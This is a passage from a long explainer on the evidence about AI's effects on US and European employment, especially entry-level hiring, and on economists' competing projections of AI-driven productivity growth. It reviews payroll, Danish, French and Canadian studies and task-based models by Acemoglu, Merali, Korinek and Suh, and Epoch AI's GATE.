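AI has had little visible effect on total employment so far. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* calls the effect on aggregate US employment muted, and Carollo and colleagues call the labour-market effects small and somewhat mixed. Researchers disagree mainly about its effect on people starting their careers.

Most studies rank occupations by their exposure to AI and check whether employment has since grown more slowly in the exposed ones, a method described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. The best-known example is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025, updated August 2026). *Canaries* uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for employers. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper sorts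 occupations into five equal groups by exposure and compares employment in each group for workers of different ages.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10%. The headline figure of the update compares those two changes:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

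There are 19% fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI than there would have been if their employment had kept pace with that of other young people. Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed young staff faster. The rate at which people left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed work. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in exposed jobs.

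The declines of 13% and 16% in earlier versions of the paper are not directly comparable with the 19%, because they came from a statistical model that allowed for shocks to individual firms, while the 19% is a plain comparison. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) calculate that the plain comparison would have given 15% for July 2025, so the gap has widened by about four points in a year. Their model-based estimates still show a decline, but the estimates became more sensitive after the economists improved their data processing, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

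### What else could explain the gap

ChatGPT arrived during several other changes that could have hurt beginners in office jobs. Interest rates had started rising in March 2022. Technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and many people now worked from home, which may make newcomers harder to train. Students had also lost months of normal schooling. Jobs exposed to AI are mostly office jobs that need a degree, so most of these changes would affect them more than jobs like waiting tables or roofing. Interest rates are the exception, since construction jobs are highly sensitive to them and have little exposure to AI.

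Brynjolfsson and colleagues test the rival explanations with a regression across more than 600 occupations:

$$\Delta E_o = \alpha + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\beta_k D_{k,o} + \gamma X_o + \varepsilon_o$$

Here ΔE is the percentage change in employment in occupation *o*, D indicates the occupation's exposure group, and X is a rival explanation, such as the occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The estimate of β₅ is the gap between the most and least exposed groups. If interest rates were the real cause of the gap, adding them to the equation would push β₅ towards zero.

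| Rival explanation added to the equation | Gap for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the result, though the measure of interest-rate sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly. Remote work explains a little of it. The economists Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work explained far more. Brynjolfsson's team attributes the disagreement mainly to the difference in data.

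Controlling for education halves the gap, and after controlling for all three factors, the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is hard to interpret because education could be either a separate cause of the gap or the means by which AI causes it. The smaller estimate is right if young graduates are struggling because of lost schooling. But if they are struggling because language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so there are few comparable jobs with which to separate the two explanations. The true gap could reasonably be anywhere between 9 and 18 points, and AI may account for only part of it.

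The pandemic also complicates the measurement. Exposed jobs for young people boomed relative to other jobs until mid-2020, then fell back to roughly their 2018 and 2019 position by November 2022. A correction should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years afterward. This is the best argument that the decline wasn't just an aftereffect of the pandemic, although it doesn't rule out a slower change that began before ChatGPT.

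More direct evidence comes from how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model (automation) from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 points lower for those in their late twenties, and almost the same for those over 50. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

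The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a national household survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial firms, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but they differ in education, health and public administration. Some of the difference comes from a change the Census Bureau made to its population estimates in 2024. Applying the 19% to the whole country would probably overstate the gap.

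### Following the firms that adopted AI

All these tests compare jobs that AI could affect. The Danish study compares workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not, which comes closer to measuring what AI has done. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces described how they used chatbots and what their employers did to encourage it. Because every Dane has an identity number, the economists could link the answers to the tax authorities' monthly records of pay and hours.

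They then compared changes, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (Y^{\text{adopters}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{adopters}}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{\text{others}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{others}}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose earnings rose 6% at workplaces that adopted chatbots and 6% at similar workplaces that did not. The estimated effect of chatbots is the difference in growth between the two groups, which is zero. Taking the difference removes the influence of things that affect both groups, such as interest rates and the business cycle. The estimate is wrong if earnings at the adopting workplaces would have grown faster or slower than at the others even without chatbots.

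In Denmark, chatbot use had almost no effect on average earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects above 1% and estimated an average time saving of 3%.

They also found that young workers in exposed occupations saw the same decline in Denmark as in the United States. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, including those that paid for their own AI tools and training, than at workplaces that did not. If AI were replacing young Danish workers, the losses should have been larger where employers had adopted it.

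Work changed in ways that pay records don't show. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time saved on other tasks, which helps explain why their hours stayed the same. Some took on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Chatbot users also moved into better-paid occupations more often than non-users. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people switched to change average earnings.

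The Danish evidence is the strongest against blaming AI, but its records stop in December 2024, before AI could handle long tasks on its own. A firm without AI may also stop hiring beginners because it expects to need fewer of them later, or because a competitor with AI has taken its customers. If hiring then fell equally at firms with and without AI, comparing them would show no effect from AI even though there was one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise similar objections to studies that compare adopters with non-adopters.

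### Graduates, France and Canada

By summer 2026, AI use was widespread enough that a shock to new graduates might have appeared in national unemployment figures. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August, when many graduates are searching for their first job. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either. Because the figures come from the Current Population Survey, they could miss a modest effect in a few occupations.

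French evidence looks more like the Stanford result. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, while total headcount has not discernibly fallen. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming is falling in both France and the United States even as the industry's output rises. Layoff announcements are weaker evidence. The French Treasury warns that firms sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

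Firms' stated plans aren't a reliable guide either. The French firms in Genre and Parpais's survey expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. But in a euro-area survey analysed by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively expect faster employment growth. Growing firms have more money to spend on AI, so the euro-area result may reflect which firms adopt AI more than how AI affects jobs.

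Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* summarises a Statistics Canada study, which found that employment grew from November 2022 to December 2025 in occupations at every level of AI exposure, although more slowly for people under 30. A later study from the agency found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. AI can't easily explain that fall, so something else was hurting young Canadians too, and it may also be behind part of the gap in other countries.

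### Productivity rose before AI spread

US labour productivity grew about 2.4% a year over roughly the three years to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to official figures reported by Axios. AI is hard to credit for this, because productivity growth picked up before most firms had adopted the technology. Money and Banking adds that the pickup also came before the investment boom, so new data centres can't have caused it. Carollo and colleagues agree and attribute the pickup to earlier factors.

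A rough calculation shows how much more productive AI would have had to make workers to account for the faster growth in output per hour. By late 2024, about halfway through the three years, output per hour was some 1.3% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. If people used AI in 5.4% of working hours, the top of the St. Louis range, each of those hours would have had to yield about 25% more than usual. At 1.3%, the bottom of the range, each would have had to yield twice as much as usual. A 25% gain is conceivable, so AI may have contributed something by then. But the start of the acceleration still needs explaining, because hardly anyone was using AI at that point.

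Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, said firms tell her they haven't yet seen the productivity gains from AI. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but that this was also true before generative AI.

The lack of a visible effect so far is weak evidence that none is coming. Firms adopting earlier technologies spent years training staff and reorganising work, and during that time measured productivity did not fully count this investment. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. The new tasks in Danish workplaces look like the same kind of investment, but they would look much the same at this stage if AI were going to disappoint.

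### More code, not much more software

AI use is deepest in programming, where the gap between more activity and more output is also easiest to measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that had to be undone did not rise. But the number of changes is a poor measure of value when management has made it the target, because a developer can split one change into two. Someone also has to review twice as many changes.

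According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not grow to match.

A simple model of bottlenecks can produce numbers like these. If writing code takes a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part *k* times as fast, releases speed up by

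$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}$$

An increase of 180% means *k* is 2.8. Releases then rise 30% if *s* is about 0.36, meaning that writing code is a little over a third of the work and the rest is reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. With that share, infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56%, and AI would have to speed up the other steps to raise them further.

Users would still have to want the extra software. If downloads don't rise, some of the new releases are probably minor updates or products with few customers, which add little to GDP. A productivity forecast based on lines of code or completed tasks would miss both problems.

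### What is established, suggestive and unknown

Data-centre investment has added to US growth and raised the prices of memory chips and the devices that contain them, although its net contribution to growth is uncertain. AI use is widespread but mostly shallow. There has been no economy-wide loss of jobs, but in US payroll data, young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind other young workers. There are similar patterns in Denmark and France.

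The timing, the concentration among beginners and the link with automated tasks suggest that AI caused some of that gap, but the Danish comparison and the Canadian figures point to other causes. A sensible starting assumption for the United States is that AI has had a modest effect on entry-level hiring in a limited set of office jobs. Building a forecast on the full 19% would be unwise.

Nobody yet knows how much AI has added to national productivity, or whether beginners who miss out on jobs now will find other work or fall behind permanently. Better data could resolve some of this uncertainty. Money and Banking points out that no one can currently link an American firm's use of AI to its prices, headcount and output, because the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis each hold only part of the data.

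## Projecting economy-wide effects from the tasks AI can do

Productivity statistics can't yet isolate AI's contribution, so economists who need a figure for 2030 or 2035 estimate which tasks AI can do, how many of those are worth handing over and how much each one saves, then convert the total into growth. Their estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to annual growth of 30%. A few assumptions account for most of that range, and readers can check the effect of each with simple arithmetic.

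### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's 0.7%

The usual starting point is a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total output rises by roughly that part's share of all costs, multiplied by the proportional saving:

$$\text{gain in TFP} \approx \text{share of costs affected} \times \text{saving on those costs}$$

Suppose firms spend $8 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and software makes bookkeeping a quarter cheaper. They save $2, so the economy can produce about 2% more with the same workers and machines. Even a large improvement in a small activity therefore adds little to total output. This calculation, known as Hulten's theorem, is an approximation for small changes, because it uses the activity's share of costs before the change, and a large saving alters that share.

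The best-known application to AI is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He calculates the cost share by multiplying the share made up of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by the fraction of those worth automating within ten years (23%). He calculates the saving by multiplying the saving on labour (27%) by labour's share of the task's cost (57%), because AI that speeds up a clerk doesn't reduce the office rent.

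$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007$$

The share of tasks affected is 4.6% (19.9% × 23%), and the cost saving on each is about 15% (27% × 57%). Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of about 0.7% after ten years. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that is the total for the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even a 0.71% gain in total factor productivity over ten years may be too high. The early studies measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn, whereas much of the remaining work depends on context. In his 2024 draft, allowing for harder tasks lowered the estimate to below 0.55%.

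These inputs are less reliable than their precision suggests. The 19.9% comes from the 2023 exposure scores, which are out of date. The 27% is the average of the results of two studies. In one, customer-service agents completed 14% more work with an AI assistant, and in the other, people wrote 40% faster with ChatGPT. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which is poor evidence on the cost of automating office work with language models.

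### How other economists reach larger numbers

Here is how Acemoglu's estimate changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. The new values are at the optimistic end of what economists have used, except the 80%, which is an arbitrary high figure.

| Change | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Labour saving of 40% instead of 27% | 1.0% |
| Saving applies to all of a task's costs, not just labour | 1.2% |
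| 40% of tasks exposed instead of 19.9% | 1.4% |
| 80% of exposed tasks worth automating instead of 23% | 2.5% |
| All four changes together | 12.8% |

Changing any one of the four inputs does not raise the estimate above 2.5%. But the inputs are multiplied together, so small differences from Acemoglu on all four move the estimate much further from his than a small difference on one.

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, differs from Acemoglu's estimate mainly in exposure. Both use a dataset that sorts tasks into five groups by how much of the task AI could do, with scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 assigned for convenience. The middle group has a score of 0.5 but contains tasks where AI could do 50% to 90% of the task. Acemoglu read the score as 50% and left the group out, because he counted only tasks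 where AI could do more than half. Arnon used the original definition and counted those tasks at 70%, which raises exposure from 19.9% to 40%. This looks like the better reading of the data, so Acemoglu's figure is probably too low.

Arnon also estimates how the effect changes over time, based on how quickly workers took up earlier technologies such as personal computers. In this projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032, after which the effect fades. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Spreading the 1.5% evenly over the decade would give 0.15 points a year, two thirds more than Arnon expects for 2027, so a treasury that used the average would overestimate growth in its next few budgets.

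The time horizon can change an annual figure even when the inputs stay the same. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of 14 projections, describes a study of Europe by Misch and colleagues at the IMF that uses Acemoglu's inputs of 19.9%, 23% and 27%. The study looks five years ahead instead of ten and projects a total gain of about 1%, or 0.2 points a year, which is nearly three times Acemoglu's annual figure.

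The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, assumes that AI saves 30% of the cost of a task. If that applies to the whole cost, it is twice Acemoglu's 15%, and combining it with his other inputs would give about 1.4% over ten years, or about 0.14 points a year. The OECD's range for the United States is 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, so its economists must also expect AI to reach a larger part of the economy. Their model lets savings in one industry lower costs in the industries it supplies, then subtracts an amount for spending that shifts towards industries AI barely affects.

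Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel apply Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and get a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his result. Changing one input could not produce that difference, because even if every exposed task were worth automating, his answer would rise only a little more than fourfold. One combination that would produce it is 40% exposure, 80% of exposed tasks worth automating and a 40% labour saving, which gives 7.3% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel also estimate the gain by historical analogy, which is reliable only if AI's effects resemble those of the earlier technology. Matching the digital wave of the late 1990s in the United States would add 0.8 points a year, and matching electricity in 1920s Europe would add 1.3.

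Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work and add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Its method differs from Acemoglu's, but a rough translation into his terms is that AI does a quarter of all tasks and eliminates their labour cost. Multiplying 0.25 by labour's 0.57 share of costs gives a gain of about 14%, close to Goldman's 15% for the decade. That decade begins only after widespread adoption, so the estimate is not a forecast for 2027. Goldman found that with past technologies, the productivity boom started about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology.

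Goldman's figure is also for labour productivity, which includes the effect of extra equipment, while Acemoglu's is for TFP. Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to convert them to labour productivity gains, so Goldman's 1.5 points correspond to roughly one point of TFP. The table below also includes an estimate by Bergeaud, who applied Acemoglu's framework to the euro area for the European Central Bank.

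| Projection | Economy | Added growth, percentage points a year | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.07 | TFP |
| Arnon | United States | 0.15 on average, 0.2 at the peak | TFP and GDP |
| IMF | Europe | 0.2 | Productivity |
| Bergeaud | Euro area | 0.3 | TFP |
| OECD | United States | 0.25 to 0.6 | TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | Not country-specific | 0.68 | TFP |
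| Aghion and Bunel, historical analogy | Not country-specific | 0.8 to 1.3 | Productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | United States | 1.5, after widespread adoption | Labour productivity |

Averaging the estimates in this table would be a mistake because they are not independent. The IMF, Bergeaud and Arnon all start from Acemoglu's framework, and several inputs appear in more than one estimate. A projection by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, also uses 1.5 points a year, but it took that number as an assumption from Goldman and another early estimate.

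### Why a 175% saving is impossible

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives a much larger estimate, that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The estimate is based on a good experiment, in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 models. AI raised their base earnings per minute by 81%, which measures speed because each acceptable task paid a fixed $15. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by a further 8%.

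Merali then puts the results into Acemoglu's formula:

$$0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57 \approx 0.199$$

A footnote gives the source of the 175%. It is 1.813 (the speed of a worker with AI, relative to one without) divided by 0.92⁵ (five more years of 8% reductions), minus 1. So 175% is the increase in output per minute. The formula needs the reduction in cost, which can never exceed 100%, because a worker who becomes twice as productive saves half the time, not all of it. A worker who is 2.751 times as productive saves

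$$1 - \frac{1}{2.751} \approx 0.64$$

and with 64% in place of 175%, the economy-wide gain falls from 20% to about 7%.

The two measures are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal when small. *AI Economics* (2026), an explainer on the same method, labels the last term "productivity gain per task". A 10% gain corresponds to a 9% saving, so the label makes little difference at that size.

Merali also drops the 23%, reasoning that running an AI model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. Restoring the 23% lowers the gain from 7% to 1.7%, a bit more than twice Acemoglu's. I would not treat either 7% or 1.7% as the right answer.

 

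The 23% figure is probably too low now that AI is much cheaper to run, but firms still have to pay to integrate it into their systems and check its output.

Two corrections favour Merali. First, the calculation uses the gain halfway through the decade, but the formula requires the gain at the end. By year ten the time saved would be 76%, which makes the total 8.6%, or 2.0% after multiplying by the 23%. Second, Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable for savings this large. If buyers kept spending the same share of their money on exposed work as it got cheaper, output would rise by about 12%. For output to rise by 20%, they would have to shift their spending towards that work until it made up about 26% of costs instead of 11%.

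The experiment is limited evidence about a whole economy. AI added $1.58 a minute to total earnings on analysis and writing, but only $0.34 on tasks with several steps and outside tools, such as building a project chart and emailing it. The smaller gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants had only a chatbot with limited tool access, so current agents might do better on these tasks. Working alone, the strongest models scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks, but people using AI averaged about 4.3 however good their model was.

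### What the formula leaves out

Even if the arithmetic is right, the formula only describes AI of a fixed ability spreading through a fixed list of tasks. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the gap between forecasts to different assumptions about AI's ability, since the high forecasts assume AGI. Merali's 8% a year allows for models improving, but only on tasks that were exposed in 2023. The exposed share stays at 19.9% for the whole decade, although a model that can work for hours on its own can do many tasks that GPT-4 could not.

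The formula also leaves out new products. Someone who applied it to the internet in 1990 might have counted the savings on postage but could not have counted web search. Arnon lists new products, new kinds of work and changes in quality among the Penn Wharton estimate's omissions. Quality could fall as well as rise.

The most important omission from Acemoglu's formula is probably AI-assisted research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three inventions. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, and then growth returned to normal. The dynamo led to decades of further inventions that relied on electricity, and the microscope made research itself more productive. Acemoglu's formula includes only the first kind of effect. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that a paper about AI's effect on the whole economy can't set the other channels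 aside so quickly, and suggests that wider use of computing in research could double productivity growth.

An early estimate by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, which Cunningham summarises, separates a one-off gain in productivity from a lasting increase in its growth rate. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, so output rises by 18% over ten years. They also assume that faster innovation raises annual growth by one percentage point. With underlying growth of 1.5% a year, productivity after 20 years would be about 35% higher without AI, 59% higher with the one-off gain, and 93% higher with both. The extra percentage point contributes more over 20 years than the one-off gain, but no experiment supports it.

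A budget projection three years ahead loses little accuracy by leaving out AI's effect on research, because a drug or material that AI helps to discover now will take years to reach production. By 2040, that effect could account for most of AI's impact on the economy.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) replace the fixed list with tasks that differ in complexity, measured by the computing power a machine would need to do them. In their model, people can do any task, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises exponentially.

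The tasks are complements, meaning that one can't easily stand in for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of total spending, and Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5. With that value, and as long as workers are scarce, their production function simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{A}{\dfrac{\Phi^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-\Phi)^2}{L}}$$

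where *Y* is output, Φ the share of tasks machines can do, *K* capital, *L* labour and *A* the general level of technology. Their starting values are Φ = 0.608, *K* = 4.6, *L* = 1 and *A* = 0.5, and wages equal what one more worker would add to output. The table works out what happens when Φ rises.

| | Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
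| Start | 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| More automation | 70% | 4.6 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| More automation, twice the capital | 70% | 9.2 | 3.49 | 2.19 | 63% |
| Automation past 82% | 85% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

In this model, automation without new investment raises output but lowers wages, because workers crowd into fewer tasks. If investment keeps up, the extra machines make the remaining tasks more valuable and wages rise. Once the share of tasks automated passes a threshold, which is 82% with the starting amount of capital, there are more workers than the human-only tasks need. The surplus workers compete directly with machines, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. Everyone stays employed in the model, so any harm to workers appears as lower wages and not as unemployment.

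Korinek and Suh model four scenarios. If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows about 2% a year and wages grow at roughly the same rate. If machines can do every task within 20 years, growth reaches 18% a year, while wages rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI rapidly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has built up. Korinek stresses in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages can fall even if full automation never arrives.

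People often quote the 18% as if it were an estimate of how powerful AI will be. It comes from this formula for growth after full automation:

$$g = \frac{A - \rho - \delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5 - 0.04 - 0.1}{2} = 0.18$$

Here ρ is how impatient people are, δ how fast equipment wears out and η how strongly they prefer steady consumption. The value *A* = 0.5 means that a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. If it produced 30 cents, growth would be 8%. Nobody knows what a dollar of fully automated capital would produce, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

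Other additions to the model also change its results. When Korinek and Suh give land or minerals a 10% role in production, wages peak after about ten years, even in the scenario that otherwise looks like business as usual, and the economy eventually stops growing. When machines also do research, output can accelerate without limit. If society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages would keep growing after machines could do all the work.

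### GATE and the return on computing power

Korinek and Suh assume how fast automation advances, whereas Epoch AI's GATE model (*GATE*, 2025) makes it depend on investment. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Developers use some of this compute to train models that can do more tasks, and the rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks already automated. Those workers add to output, part of which pays for more compute.

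Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE, says that treating labour as something an economy can accumulate drives the model's results. A country can double its chips in two years, but no amount of investment would double its human workforce that fast.

In its default run, the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) projects growth above 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. A second version assumes that developers capture little of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible and displaced workers never change jobs. Growth in that version is still 12% a year by the time AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

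The model's default run does not match current conditions. It projects that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. The four biggest American spenders on AI were on course to spend $0.72 trillion in 2026. The optimal figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and reaching full automation even a few years sooner would pay for a huge upfront investment. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little, but it is at least as likely that investors know something the model leaves out.

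Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) notes that its model assumes software can replace people at every task, although many tasks would need robots. This may overstate growth, but the model also omits some sources of growth, such as improvements in technology outside AI. A single planner makes all investment decisions in the interest of consumers, so there are no competing firms. The model has no prices, wages or interest rates, so a central bank can't use it to forecast inflation. Epoch AI advises readers not to treat the results as precise predictions, and according to Cunningham, the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

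### How hard tasks and slow sectors limit growth

The disagreement between Acemoglu and Epoch AI is partly about how much the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest. Suppose AI could do a share *f* of all tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, and that everyone who used to do them moved to the remaining work. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, total work could still rise by no more than a factor of

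$$(1-f)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

With GATE's default elasticity of about 0.61, the limit would be about 2.5 times the original amount of work if AI did 30% of tasks, or 1.7 times if displaced workers never moved to other tasks. At 50% of tasks it would be nearly six times, and at 90% more than 300 times. The tasks AI can't do matter most at first, but the limit rises quickly as automation approaches 100%.

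A limit on the amount of work doesn't by itself limit the growth rate, which depends on how quickly the economy reaches that limit. An economy that became 2.5 times as large in five years would grow 20% a year, but if it took 20 years, it would grow less than 5% a year. GATE's forecasts of rapid growth therefore depend as much on fast adoption as on weak bottlenecks, and Potlogea and Ho's critics have pointed out that the model doesn't represent the spread of AI through firms.

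The same problem arises between industries, where economists call it Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in 1800, but their pay has to keep up with other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. If people still want concerts, nursing and teaching, those services take a growing share of spending. If AI raises productivity 10% a year in industries that make up a fifth of spending, and productivity grows 1% elsewhere, overall productivity grows 2.8%. Once those industries shrink to a tenth of spending, growth falls to 1.9%, even though AI is improving as quickly as before.

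Economists disagree about whether shifts between industries will add to AI's effect on growth or reduce it. The OECD reduces its estimate because it expects spending to move towards industries where productivity grows slowly. Arnon adds a permanent 0.04 percentage points a year because software and professional services, which are heavily exposed to AI, have faster productivity growth and have been growing as a share of the economy. Data on which industries gain share in current-price GDP as AI gets cheaper could help decide between these views.

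Potlogea and Ho consider Baumol effects overrated because growth accelerated in the GATE model even when they made the bottlenecks much tighter. But GATE is built on the assumption that every task becomes automatable once there is enough compute, so no bottleneck lasts. A skeptic who thinks nursing or teaching will always need people has no reason to accept that assumption.

### Which data would show a projection failing

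In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Shenk traces the gap between the forecasts to three disagreements and names public data that could settle each one.

Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about how far AI will progress on hard tasks. Acemoglu thinks work such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers will remain hard for AI because it is difficult to say when someone has done it well. Korinek thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and AI will master progressively harder ones. Shenk suggests testing these views by watching pay by occupation. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses, teachers and electricians hold steady, that would fit Acemoglu's account. If pay gaps between occupations narrow as AI spreads, faster than retraining could explain, that would fit Korinek's.

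Wages may be a slow test, though. In the American payroll data, young people in exposed jobs lost ground in employment while their base pay hardly moved, and in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario wages rise before they collapse. Workers' share of national income should fall sooner than wages do. Acemoglu's projection can be checked more quickly through its inputs. He expects AI to affect 4.6% of tasks after ten years, and the St. Louis Fed study already put AI use at 1.3% to 5.4% of working hours by late 2024. If a new survey finds a share well above 5%, with time savings near 27%, his projection is too low.

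The OECD and Goldman Sachs disagree about how quickly institutions will adopt AI. Medical AI must satisfy device regulators, malpractice law and insurers' payment rules, however good it is. Shenk would look at whether adoption in health care and other regulated sectors is speeding up or levelling off. In May 2026, Census data showed adoption below 10% in most sectors, which favoured the skeptics. Goldman's projection is very hard to refute with such figures, because the ten years of faster growth it projects start only when about half of businesses have adopted AI, and the Census Bureau's latest figure is a quarter.

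The last disagreement is over whether AI can automate research, which would turn a one-time gain into permanently faster growth. Shenk proposes watching patents per dollar of research spending, the time from starting a project to filing its first patent, and success rates in clinical trials. He found no upturn in scientific productivity as of May. The mathematical proofs since then are real discoveries, but a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a new drug still has to go through trials. Patent counts could mislead because AI makes applications easier to write, whether or not the inventions are any good. Clinical trial results are harder to inflate, but they will take years.

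## Collecting and scoring expert forecasts

Economists' projections of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred, and the data that could resolve the disagreement will take years to arrive. In the meantime, a finance ministry can ask people who study the question for numerical forecasts and check them against official statistics as they come out. The most thorough attempt at this is a survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026, which took respondents eight hours on average.

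### Respondents and questions

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI professionals, and got responses from 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at companies that build or apply advanced models and 25 at policy institutes. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the economists study either AI or growth and technology more broadly, and only two came from a separate list of very well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

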